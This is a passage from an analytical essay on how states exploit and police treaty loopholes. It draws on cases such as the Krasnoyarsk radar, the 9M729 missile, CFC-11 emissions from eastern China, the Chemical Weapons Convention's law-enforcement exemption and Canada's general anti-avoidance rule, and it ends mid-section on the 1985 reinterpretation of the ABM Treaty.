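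The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned the use of the credits in the European Union, their main market, from 1 January 2013, with a few months' grace for companies settling their 2012 emissions. One reason was that the credits conflicted with another treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Under the protocol, governments had agreed to phase out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant, and European countries were helping to pay for this in developing countries. At the same time, European companies were buying credits that rewarded factories for making as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed.

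Like the nuclear exporters after India's test in 1974, the buyers could act without the sellers' consent. But their ban did not make anyone destroy HFC-23, and the Environmental Investigation Agency accused China of threatening to release it if the payments stopped. India later ordered its five producers to capture and burn the gas, according to Cooling Post's *India to cease emitting HFC23*. Producers probably should have been required to do this from the start, since it cost so little.

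### Chemicals used to make other chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has phased out more than 100 ozone-depleting substances, but it does not limit their use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. When a country reports its production, it subtracts any amount used entirely as feedstock. The phase-out of HCFC-22 therefore covers its use in refrigerators but not in making plastics, and factories can keep producing it, along with its byproduct HFC-23, for as long as plastics manufacturers want it.

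The negotiators left feedstock out because they expected its use to decline and only 0.5 per cent of it to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues found both assumptions wrong in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026). Feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now leaks into the air, roughly seven times the expected share. For carbon tetrachloride, 4.3 per cent leaks. If nothing changes, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover around 2073, about seven years late (range six to eleven years).

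Part of the growth comes from making the gases that replaced the banned refrigerants. In Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, Luke Western, one of the researchers, compared this to charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels.

Nobody seems to have set out to exploit this gap. The drafters made a forecast, and companies followed the rules based on it. Scientists noticed because they found more of these substances in the atmosphere than they expected. They discovered illegal production of CFC-11 the same way, but leaks from lawful feedstock don't violate any limit.

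### Ships that move pollution from the air to the sea

In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, lowered the limit on sulphur in marine fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent. Ships may instead use equipment that cuts emissions to the air just as effectively. Many shipowners installed scrubbers, which spray water through the exhaust, to keep burning cheaper high-sulphur fuel. The most common type, the open-loop scrubber, takes in seawater and pumps it back overboard after it has become acidic and picked up metals and oily residues.

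A scrubber meets the sulphur limit because the limit applies only to air emissions. The agency knew about the washwater and issued guidelines on its acidity and some of its contents. The 1982 law of the sea convention requires states not to turn one type of pollution into another when they act against marine pollution, but a port inspector can do little to enforce such a general duty.

The clearest restrictions have come from ports and coastal states. Singapore banned discharges from open-loop scrubbers in its port in 2020. Denmark, Finland and Sweden banned them in their territorial waters from July 2025, and the countries of the north-east Atlantic agreed that year to ban them in ports and other internal waters from July 2027. A ship can switch to cleaner fuel near the coast and use its scrubber further out, so these bans protect harbours better than they protect the ocean.

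### How the Montreal Protocol could be tightened repeatedly

Most treaties change only by amendment, which can take years and binds only the states that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for chemicals it already controls. A party proposes a new reduction schedule at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the schedule if it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new schedule takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it. By contrast, a member of the whaling convention can escape a new catch limit by objecting in time.

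The parties adjusted the protocol six times between 1990 and 2007. CDM Watch's 2010 submission sets out what the last of these changes did to the HCFC schedule for developing countries:

| Step | Old schedule | After the 2007 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Reference level | 2015 | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| 10 per cent cut | None | 2015 |
| 35 per cent cut | None | 2020 |
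| 67.5 per cent cut | None | 2025 |
| 97.5 per cent cut | None | 2030 |
| Complete phase-out | 2040 | 2040 |

Both schedules ended in 2040, but the old one would have let these countries continue at their 2015 level until then. The new schedule still had a familiar weakness, because the parties announced in 2007 that output in 2009 and 2010 would set the limits. This gave producers two years' notice and a reason to make more.

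The Montreal Protocol's quick adjustment procedure only partly explains how its limits were tightened, since governments still had to want stricter ones. In practice they have adopted adjustments by consensus. Agreement was easier because substitutes were available, some of the companies that made the old chemicals could profit from the new ones, and a multilateral fund helped developing countries with the costs. The board of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) could also change its methods without ratification, but its stricter rule applied to existing plants only as their crediting periods ended, and many of those who profited from the old rule opposed the change.

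Adjustment can change the amounts and dates for listed chemicals but cannot add new ones. The parties needed an amendment, agreed at Kigali in 2016, to bring HFCs under the treaty and to require factories to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. The feedstock exclusion is part of the treaty's definition of production, so removing it would probably take an amendment as well.

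## Can verification catch conduct that the text allows?

Scientists noticed the leaks from chemical feedstock by measuring the gases in the air, even though no factory had exceeded a limit. Treaty parties seldom verify each other's compliance this way. Inspectors normally compare what they find with the treaty's definitions, so conduct that uses a true loophole passes inspection. Under New START, an inspector who found a B-52 loaded with cruise missiles would still have had to count it as one warhead.

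Verification can still give early notice of conduct that the text allows. The United States tracked the Soviet orbital missile's tests and gained time to bring new radars into service, although the tracking could not settle whether the missile was lawful. New START included a right to raise the question of a new kind of weapon in a joint commission, a right that goes back to START I, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Verification can also expose a false claim to an exemption, because such a claim usually implies facts that others can check.

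No independent body judged compliance with the American–Soviet treaties. As Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, each side collected its own data from satellites and, later, inspections, and decided for itself whether the other was complying. It could then take complaints to the joint commission. The verification rules were designed to reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond, which is a lower standard than catching every breach.

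### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Its drafters paid particular attention to large radars, because a nationwide defence would need big phased-array ones to track incoming warheads. A government could stockpile interceptors in secret and deploy them fairly quickly, but according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), the Soviet Union needed five to seven years to build one of these radars and could not hide the work from satellites.

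Both countries also wanted such radars to warn them of an attack. The treaty therefore barred each country from deploying new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border that faces outward can detect incoming missiles, but it cannot track them over the country's interior or guide interceptors there.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), both sides promised not to deploy powerful phased-array radars outside the permitted categories, except for "tracking objects in outer space" or for verification. The United States had asked for the right to approve radars built for these purposes, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviet Union refused both requests.

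In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Its receiver building would be 270 feet tall, but American analysts had missed it for a year or more, perhaps because they had no reason to search that region.

The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking spacecraft and argued that nobody could judge its compliance until it was operating. But outsiders could already see where it stood, which way it faced and much of its design, and all three were poorly suited to tracking spacecraft. Podvig and Woolf report that Soviet representatives eventually had to concede this in the treaty's commission.

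*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes documents that show what each government knew. In June 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar would close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. In December Vitaly Katayev, an official on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, admitted in an internal memo that the radar violated the treaty. Former Soviet officials have since said that they first considered a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, but that building on permafrost there would have been difficult and expensive. They expected the United States to treat the change as a technical violation.

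In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought three members of the US Congress to the site, where the party took over 1,000 photographs. The visitors found the radar ill-suited both to tracking spacecraft and to guiding interceptors. They thought it was meant for early warning but was too far from completion to count as a violation yet. Koch and colleagues rightly reject that last point. The rule on large radars was useful because such radars took years to build, and waiting until one worked would have used up most of the warning time.

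The Soviet Union tried to get something in return for giving up the radar. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a leadership memo from November 1987 held by the National Security Archive, suggests dropping the dispute if the United States gave up its own new radars in Greenland and Britain. It adds that, as a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the equipment in exchange for an American promise to stay in the treaty for ten years. The complaint about the American radars had some merit, since they stood outside American territory, but Washington replied that it was only modernising radars the treaty already allowed.

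Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. The following month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman finds that dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memo.

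The Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation that the Soviet Union presented as an exempt use. The excuse failed because it depended on physical facts. A radar that was good at both tracking satellites and warning of missiles would have been much harder to challenge, and the treaty gave the United States no right to advance notice of one.

### The 9M729 missile and the rules on test launches

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it did not restrict missiles for ships or aircraft. Developers may want to test those missiles from land, so the drafters wrote an exemption for such tests. Under Article VII, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, a cruise missile does not count as ground-launched if it is "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode" and its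 developers launch it at a test site from a fixed launcher used only for testing.

In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained how the United States believed Russia had abused this exemption. According to ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia tested the same cruise missile, the 9M729, in two ways:

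| Launcher | Distance flown | When such a test was lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Well over 500 km | If the missile was meant for ships or aircraft |
| Mobile | Under 500 km | If the missile could not fly 500 km or more |

Each kind of flight could look lawful on its own, but together the flights showed that the missile could fly a banned distance and that a mobile launcher could fire it.

If the American account is right, this was a violation, and the exemption was used to hide it. The exemption did not apply to a missile meant for use on land, however its developers tested it. Keeping the test flights short did not make the missile compliant either. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance flown in a test, but a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel.

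The dispute therefore depended on whether both launchers had fired the same missile. Russia denied any violation. After the United States published the missile's name, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said it could not reach the banned ranges. It apparently also maintained that a different missile had made the long flights. Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence on this point was probably convincing. The United States showed that evidence to some NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. Coats said Washington had given Moscow detailed information about the flights. Both accounts may be true, because the details of a flight do not prove which missile made it.

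Inspectors could not help, because their right to inspect had expired in May 2001, after 13 years. The negotiators had allowed three years to destroy the old missiles and ten more to check that nobody was replacing them. Koch and colleagues write that this seemed adequate or better at the time. Extending the inspections might not have been enough, because the negotiators had designed them for the missiles of the 1980s and not to measure the range of new ones.

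American agencies were also slow to reach a conclusion. In 2014, the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested that they had needed six years because either analysts disagreed about the missile's range or the early flights had stayed below 500 kilometres. Coats later said that the long flights came first, which makes the second explanation unlikely. The long flights may have looked like permitted tests until analysts connected them with the mobile launcher.

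The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014, but the treaty's commission did not meet to discuss the accusation until late 2016. The United States withheld the missile's name for another year. Russia responded with accusations about American drones, target missiles and launchers for missile defence. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

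### A red box settles a problem under START

START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, prohibited the parties from increasing the number of warheads on an existing type of missile. A party could have evaded this by calling an old missile a new type, so the treaty required a new type to be substantially different. Inspectors also had to be able to tell the two types apart by visible differences related to how the missiles worked.

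In the early 2000s Russia was producing only one type of intercontinental missile, the single-warhead Topol-M. Its older missiles with multiple warheads were wearing out, so the number of warheads it could deliver from land was set to fall steeply. In 2007 it tested a Topol-M with multiple warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally have been a violation, arguably a significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States apparently decided not to pursue it. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar and attach a red-painted box to the front of the missile's container. Inspectors could then distinguish two otherwise essentially identical missiles.

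The red box kept Russia within the letter of the treaty, while both governments knew that the missile defeated one of its rules. Two parties can agree to relax an obligation between themselves, so this was not deception. But it shows how much a joint commission depends on what its members want. The United States pursued the Krasnoyarsk radar violation for six years, although the radar had doubtful military value. The Reagan administration also had a political motive for publicising that violation, since it was reinterpreting the treaty that the radar violated to allow its own missile defence programme.

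### Finding a banned gas in the air

CFC-11 is an ozone-depleting gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010, apart from exempt uses. Old foam and equipment continue to leak the gas, but emissions should have declined steadily. CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a roughly known rate, so scientists can estimate emissions from how quickly its concentration in the air falls.

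After 2012 the concentration fell more slowly than expected. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, announced that annual emissions had risen by more than 13,000 tonnes. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* puts them at about 59,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, roughly 25 per cent above the 2002–2012 average.

The global figures could not show where the gas came from. To locate the source, scientists used frequent measurements from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They ran computer models with weather data to work out which regions the polluted air had crossed, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*,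 Rigby and colleagues (2019) estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. This increase, which came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

The scientists did this without access to any factory, but campaigners gathered evidence on the ground. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* says its investigators found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers in 2018. This helped explain how factories were using the gas, which air samples could not show.

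China responded with more enforcement and inspections. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, and emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. NOAA (2021) attributes about 60 per cent (±30 percentage points) of the global decline from 2014–2017 levels to eastern China. The timing strongly suggests that exposure and the crackdown caused the fall, although nobody knows how many producers would have stopped anyway.

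Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021) calls this the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol. It was fairly easy to correct, because the Chinese government could act against the producers without giving up anything it valued. The Soviet and Russian governments, by contrast, had ordered the radar and the missile themselves.

The monitoring had gaps. Scientists never located the source of the remaining increase or of its later decline. NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* suggests that the remaining cuts probably came from a region without suitable stations. Gosan detects little from western China. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports a similar problem with another controlled gas. Its global emissions rose by about 3,000 tonnes a year, but the estimates for eastern China were so uncertain that the region might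 account for all of the increase or none of it.

Air sampling can reveal loopholes as well as violations because it measures the pollution the treaty is meant to reduce. A station detects a tonne of gas whether it came from an illegal foam factory or a lawful feedstock plant. Arms control rarely has an equivalent, because a warhead in storage gives off nothing a distant station could detect.

### How much does a state have to reveal?

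Inspectors can see what satellites cannot, but they may also learn things unrelated to the treaty. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security arrangements and found that each had to balance transparency against secrecy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which favours transparency, a member can request an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the other cannot refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. The United States rejected one proposed method of verifying compliance because it might expose companies' proprietary information. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a party to the convention, until defectors exposed it.

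Governments also hide weaknesses. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites, and it illustrated the claim with a drawing of the Sary Shagan test site. According to Hoffman, Velikhov proposed in 1987 to invite Americans to visit. Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would realise how old the equipment was, and the leadership rejected the proposal. Secrecy hid the Soviet Union's best evidence against the Pentagon's claim until July 1989, when Americans visited and the physicist Frank von Hippel found "sort of a relic".

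Inspectors can reduce the conflict by measuring only what the treaty requires. A few days before the visit to Sary Shagan, American and Soviet scientists took radiation detectors aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* to test whether they could detect a nuclear warhead on a missile. Inspectors can count a warhead once they know it is present, without learning its design. Even so, the Soviet hosts rehearsed the visit for weeks because they feared the detectors would reveal too much about the design.

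The accuser also has secrets to protect. Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information about the 9M729 to learn how the United States had detected it. He may well have been right, but an accused state also needs details to answer a charge, and other governments need them to decide whom to believe. Secrecy was less of a problem at Krasnoyarsk, because the location and orientation of a huge building were hard to dispute and revealed little about American intelligence methods.

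### What follows detection?

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961) that even a very good inspection system would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". The parties to a treaty therefore had to plan their response as carefully as their inspections.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the responses to treaty violations that Iklé considered. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to be hard to sustain, and thought world opinion was weak because "memory is so short". Among military responses, he distinguished restorative measures, which only return the parties to where they would have been without the treaty, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. Restorative measures deter poorly because a cheater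 gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught, or in Iklé's words, "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures deter better, but the injured state has to spend more on weapons and risk a faster arms race.

The end of the INF Treaty mostly restored the United States' right to build the missiles that Russia was already deploying. Russia has since dropped the post-treaty moratorium on such missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, which also describes American plans for new ground launchers.

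Roberts replied to Iklé forty years later that states had gained many more tools. Treaties now had their own commissions and inspectorates, the UN Security Council had formal duties under several of them, and governments had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. But he also saw new difficulties. Many of America's allies had come to distrust its evidence, and states not threatened by a violation had little reason to help punish it.

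Krasnoyarsk supports a modest version of his optimism. The Reagan administration threatened few specific penalties, and its main diplomatic threat was not very credible. It said in March 1987 that compliance was "an essential prerequisite" for new agreements, but nine months later it signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. Still, it kept insisting that the radar be dismantled, and warned that the Senate might not approve START otherwise. Gorbachev wanted START more than he wanted the radar. Koch and colleagues studied four major cases of non-compliance and found that this was the only one the parties resolved peacefully. Because they studied only violations, their sample provides little evidence of how often the prospect of detection prevents them.

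A true loophole makes Iklé's question harder, because the injured state has detected no breach. It can ask for a change to the text, offer something in exchange, or leave. The ABM and INF treaties both let a party withdraw over "extraordinary events" that jeopardised its supreme interests, whether or not the other side had broken a rule. In May 1972 the American delegation stated that if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, that could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. Five years passed without such an agreement, and the Soviet Union lawfully added warheads to its missiles, but the United States stayed in the treaty. Leaving would also have freed the Soviet Union to build a nationwide missile defence.

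## Did clauses on good faith and purpose hold up?

A state that exploits a true loophole breaks no specific rule, but its rival can still argue that it is acting in bad faith or defeating the treaty's purpose. International law has general rules against both, and drafters have sometimes added stronger ones to their treaties. These rules could in principle close almost any gap, but they have seldom stopped a government when the treaty's wording allowed what it was doing.

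### The default rules in the Vienna Convention

The general law of treaties is set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States has never ratified it, but accepts most of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Three articles deal with good faith and purpose:

- Article 18 covers a state that has signed a treaty but is not yet bound by it. The state must avoid acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, until it makes clear that it won't become a party.
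- Article 26 covers treaties in force. The parties must perform them "in good faith".
- Article 31 covers interpretation. It gives a treaty's terms their "ordinary meaning", in context and "in the light of its object and purpose".

Article 18 applies only for a limited time. It did not cover the equipment that the Soviet army sent beyond the Urals, because the army had moved it before the Soviet Union signed the CFE treaty. The duty can also end as soon as one signatory makes clear that it will not ratify. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984). The report found that the Soviet Union had probably deployed the banned SS-16 missile and so had probably broken its duty not to defeat the purpose of the unratified SALT II treaty. But it counted this as a breach of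 law only up to 1981, when the United States itself ended the duty by making clear that it would not ratify. After that, both countries had only a political commitment.

The report also took a broad view of what defeats a treaty, counting the encryption of missile test data before 1981 as a legal violation. That view is defensible, since neither side would keep a treaty it could not verify, but it comes close to treating a duty not to defeat the treaty as a duty to obey its individual clauses.

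Once a treaty is in force, its purpose mainly affects how people read its words. Article 31 helps a reader choose between a word's possible meanings, such as the wider and narrower senses of "orbit" in the Outer Space Treaty. It helps much less where the text has no word to interpret. SALT I was meant to restrain offensive weapons, but nobody could read a limit on launchers as a limit on the warheads inside them. A treaty's purposes can also conflict. In the whaling case, the ICJ noted that the convention aimed both to conserve whales and to exploit them sustainably, and found that these aims justified neither a broad nor a narrow reading of the research exemption.

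The lawyers who drafted the Vienna Convention considered adding to Article 26 a duty not to frustrate a treaty's purpose, but left it out because they thought good faith already implied it. The ICJ has been more cautious, holding in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". In 1986, however, it had found that the United States deprived a friendship treaty with Nicaragua of its object and purpose by attacking Nicaraguan territory and imposing a trade embargo. A state can therefore breach a treaty's purpose separately from its clauses, but armed attacks on a partner in a friendship treaty are an unusually plain case, and loopholes are usually much subtler.

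### The non-circumvention clause in SALT II

Drafters who don't want to rely on what good faith implies can add a non-circumvention clause, in which each party promises not to defeat the treaty by means the text does not list. In Article XII of SALT II, as published by the American Presidency Project, each party promises not to get around the treaty's provisions by using other states "or in any other manner".

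The clause protects the treaty's provisions but does not mention its purpose. A government could argue that it had not circumvented a provision that never applied to its weapon. In January 1979, Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator, had described the planned commitment more broadly, as covering "the purposes of the agreements".

An earlier draft appears to have covered transfers to other states separately. The contents page of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) lists one article on circumvention and another on transfers, but the signed treaty has only the circumvention article. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, expressly forbade the parties to transfer missile defences to other states. Leaving out the transfer article spared America's allies an explicit ban, but they could not tell how far the general circumvention clause still restricted transfers.

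The allies worried mainly about cruise missiles, small unmanned aircraft that carry a warhead. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979) describes their fear that they would not be able to buy American missiles or the technology to build their own. The Soviet Union reportedly thought the clause covered even components and blueprints, while the United States insisted that it did not stop such transfers. In December 1977 the American defence secretary and secretary of state both had to reassure NATO ministers at a meeting.

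A protocol to the treaty added to the worry by barring the deployment of ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres until the end of 1981. A newspaper report of the time, *Some misgivings in Europe* (Papers Past), pointed out that a missile within that limit could not reach Soviet territory from Western Europe. European governments suspected that the temporary limit would become permanent once the Soviet Union made its extension a condition of further talks.

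The Joint Chiefs of Staff had similar doubts. According to a note published with Zbigniew Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, they wanted "explicit assurances" that they could share cruise missile technology with allies. Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, recommended giving them only general assurances about strengthening NATO. The United States did tell the Soviet Union during the talks, and the public after the signing, that the clause would not change its existing cooperation with allies.

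The Soviet Union invoked the clause after the United States began basing new nuclear missiles in Western Europe in late 1983. In a note delivered in January 1984 and then published in the newspaper *Izvestia*, it accused the United States of circumventing SALT II through other states. The Congressional Record reprints the American reply, which relied on the earlier statements about cooperation with allies.

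The Soviet charge made some sense as an argument from purpose. A missile in West Germany that can hit the Soviet Union serves many of the same military purposes as a longer-range missile in North Dakota, but it did not count towards the SALT II totals. The treaty's wording supported the charge less, because its one limit on such missiles was in the protocol, which would have expired in 1981 even if the United States had ratified SALT II. The American case also had a weakness, because it relied, as it had over the SS-19, on a unilateral statement that the Soviet Union had not accepted.

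There was no outside judge to settle the dispute, and the United States kept deploying the missiles. It removed them from Europe only under the INF Treaty of 1987.

### Banning a weapon by its purpose

The general purpose criterion makes purpose part of the definition of the banned item. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar test:

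1. Can the chemical cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes?
2. Does its holder intend it for a permitted purpose? These are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.
3. Do the type and quantity fit that purpose?

A chemical that meets the first condition but fails either of the others is a chemical weapon. The chlorine used at Ypres would have counted as one while still in its cylinders. The last condition matters because intentions are hard to prove, but inspectors can compare a stock of chemicals with the needs of the factory that holds it.

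Even this definition does not cover herbicides, because it is limited to harm to people and animals, as India's authority for the convention explains in NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*. The drafters had not forgotten herbicides, since the convention's preamble recognises that other agreements and principles of international law prohibit them as a method of warfare.

The criterion has worked well for chemicals that the drafters did not list. The convention's schedules list chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must monitor, but they don't limit the ban. According to the British government, Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English town of Salisbury in March 2018. No chemical of that family was on the schedules at the time, but the Novichok was still a chemical weapon because nobody could claim a permitted purpose for it. Russia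 denied responsibility, so it had no need to argue about the definition.

The parties did have to change the schedules to bring Novichok agents under the rules on declaration and inspection, and they agreed to do so in November 2019. It was the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect. In August 2020, two months after the new entries came into force, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The general ban covered this agent, even though the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, found that it resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the schedules.

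### The exemption for police use

The fourth permitted purpose, "law enforcement including domestic riot control", has caused more trouble. The convention defines riot control agents as irritants whose effects soon disappear, but it does not define law enforcement or specify whether the police may use anything stronger. The word "including" suggests that riot control is only one kind of law enforcement.

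The problem was known before the convention came into force. The Harvard Sussex Program's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (1994) considered whether the wording on law enforcement could be read to permit such chemicals as weapons of war, and favoured the view that this wording did not limit the general purpose criterion at all. That seems correct, but it leaves open what police may use at home. The disclosure rules add to the problem, because a state must declare the name and formula of each riot control agent it holds but need not declare other chemicals for law enforcement unless they are on Schedule 1, the strictest list. Ordinary tear gas can therefore get more scrutiny than a far more dangerous sedative.

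In October 2002, armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian forces pumped a sedative through the ventilation system and then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the drug and the lack of prompt medical care. Russia's health minister said the drug was based on fentanyl, an opioid used in anaesthesia. British government scientists later found traces of two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors' clothing.

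Russia could plausibly call this law enforcement, since its forces were freeing hostages in its own capital. No other state formally challenged Russia under the convention. The European Court of Human Rights, which judged the case under a different treaty, ruled in 2011 that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly, but it did not condemn the decision to use the gas.

The larger danger is that police programmes give governments a lawful reason to develop sedatives and the equipment to spread them, both of which soldiers could use in a war. There is public evidence that China and Israel, as well as Russia, have acquired or developed weapons of this kind.

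In December 2021, 19 years after the siege, the convention's members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, for an understanding that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against it. The understanding covers only aerosols, and its legal force is uncertain. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a later agreement "between the parties" counts in interpreting a treaty, but a majority can't easily turn its view into an agreement with members that opposed it. Even so, a government that repeated the Moscow operation would now find it harder to argue that the convention's members had tolerated it.

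### How tax courts deal with avoidance

National tax authorities face legal but unwelcome schemes far more often than treaty parties do, and many countries have given them a general anti-avoidance rule. It lets the authority cancel a tax benefit that a taxpayer obtained by following the letter of the law. Canada has had one since 1988. In its original form, the rule required a court to ask three questions:

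1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit?
2. Did the taxpayer arrange the transaction mainly for some genuine purpose other than that benefit? If so, the rule doesn't apply.
3. If not, does the result frustrate the purpose of the provisions that the taxpayer relied on?

A tax motive alone doesn't show that someone has abused a tax rule, because governments often want people to act for tax reasons. For example, someone who pays into a pension only to reduce their tax bill is doing what the legislature intended.

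*Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2023, shows how the test works. The company had once developed drugs and had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law generally lets a company set old losses against later profits, but restricts this after a change of control to stop profitable businesses from buying failed ones for their losses. "Control" ordinarily means a majority of the votes.

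An investment firm, Matco, acquired rights to only 35 per cent of the voting shares, but a contract gave it most of the practical benefits of control. With Matco's help, the company became an investment fund and used the old deductions to shelter its income from tax. Only the third question was still in dispute when the case reached the Supreme Court. The judges ruled 7 to 1 that Matco had gained the functional equivalent of control, and that this defeated the purpose of the restriction.

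The rule worked, but judges disagreed about how to apply it. The first judge to hear the case, in 2019, found no abuse. Justice Suzanne Côté, who dissented in the Supreme Court, argued that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test based on votes. Her objection is serious because a business needs to know what the law allows before it signs a contract, and this dispute concerned tax years that had ended more than a decade earlier. Canada broadened the rule in 2024, so it can now apply when the tax benefit was one of the main purposes of a transaction.

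States have put a similar test into treaties. A convention drawn up by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lets governments refuse a benefit under a tax treaty if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. About 100 jurisdictions have signed it since 2017. But national authorities apply the test to companies and individuals, who can appeal to national courts. The governments have not agreed to let anyone judge their own tax policies by this test.

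### The new reading of the ABM Treaty in 1985

An appeal to purpose can also loosen a treaty. In March 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to defend the United States against missiles, partly with weapons in space. Podvig and Woolf note that a defence of American territory was incompatible with the ABM Treaty. At first the administration defended the programme on modest grounds. When the Soviet Union complained in January 1984, the official answer, according to the Congressional Record, was that "the ABM Treaty does not prohibit research".

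That answer would not cover tests of space weapons. Article V of the treaty forbids the parties to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article II defines a missile defence system as one to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D provides that if systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, appear later, the parties will discuss specific limits on them and agree on any amendment.

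In October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of these newer systems. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the argument. It went roughly as follows:

1. Article II covers only the three kinds of component that existed in 1972.
2. Article V uses that definition, so its ban on tests in space does not apply to lasers.
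3. If Article II had covered future technology, the parties would not have needed Statement D.
4. Statement D begins by giving its purpose, which is to uphold the limits on deployment. It therefore leaves testing free.

The dispute came down to one group of weapons:

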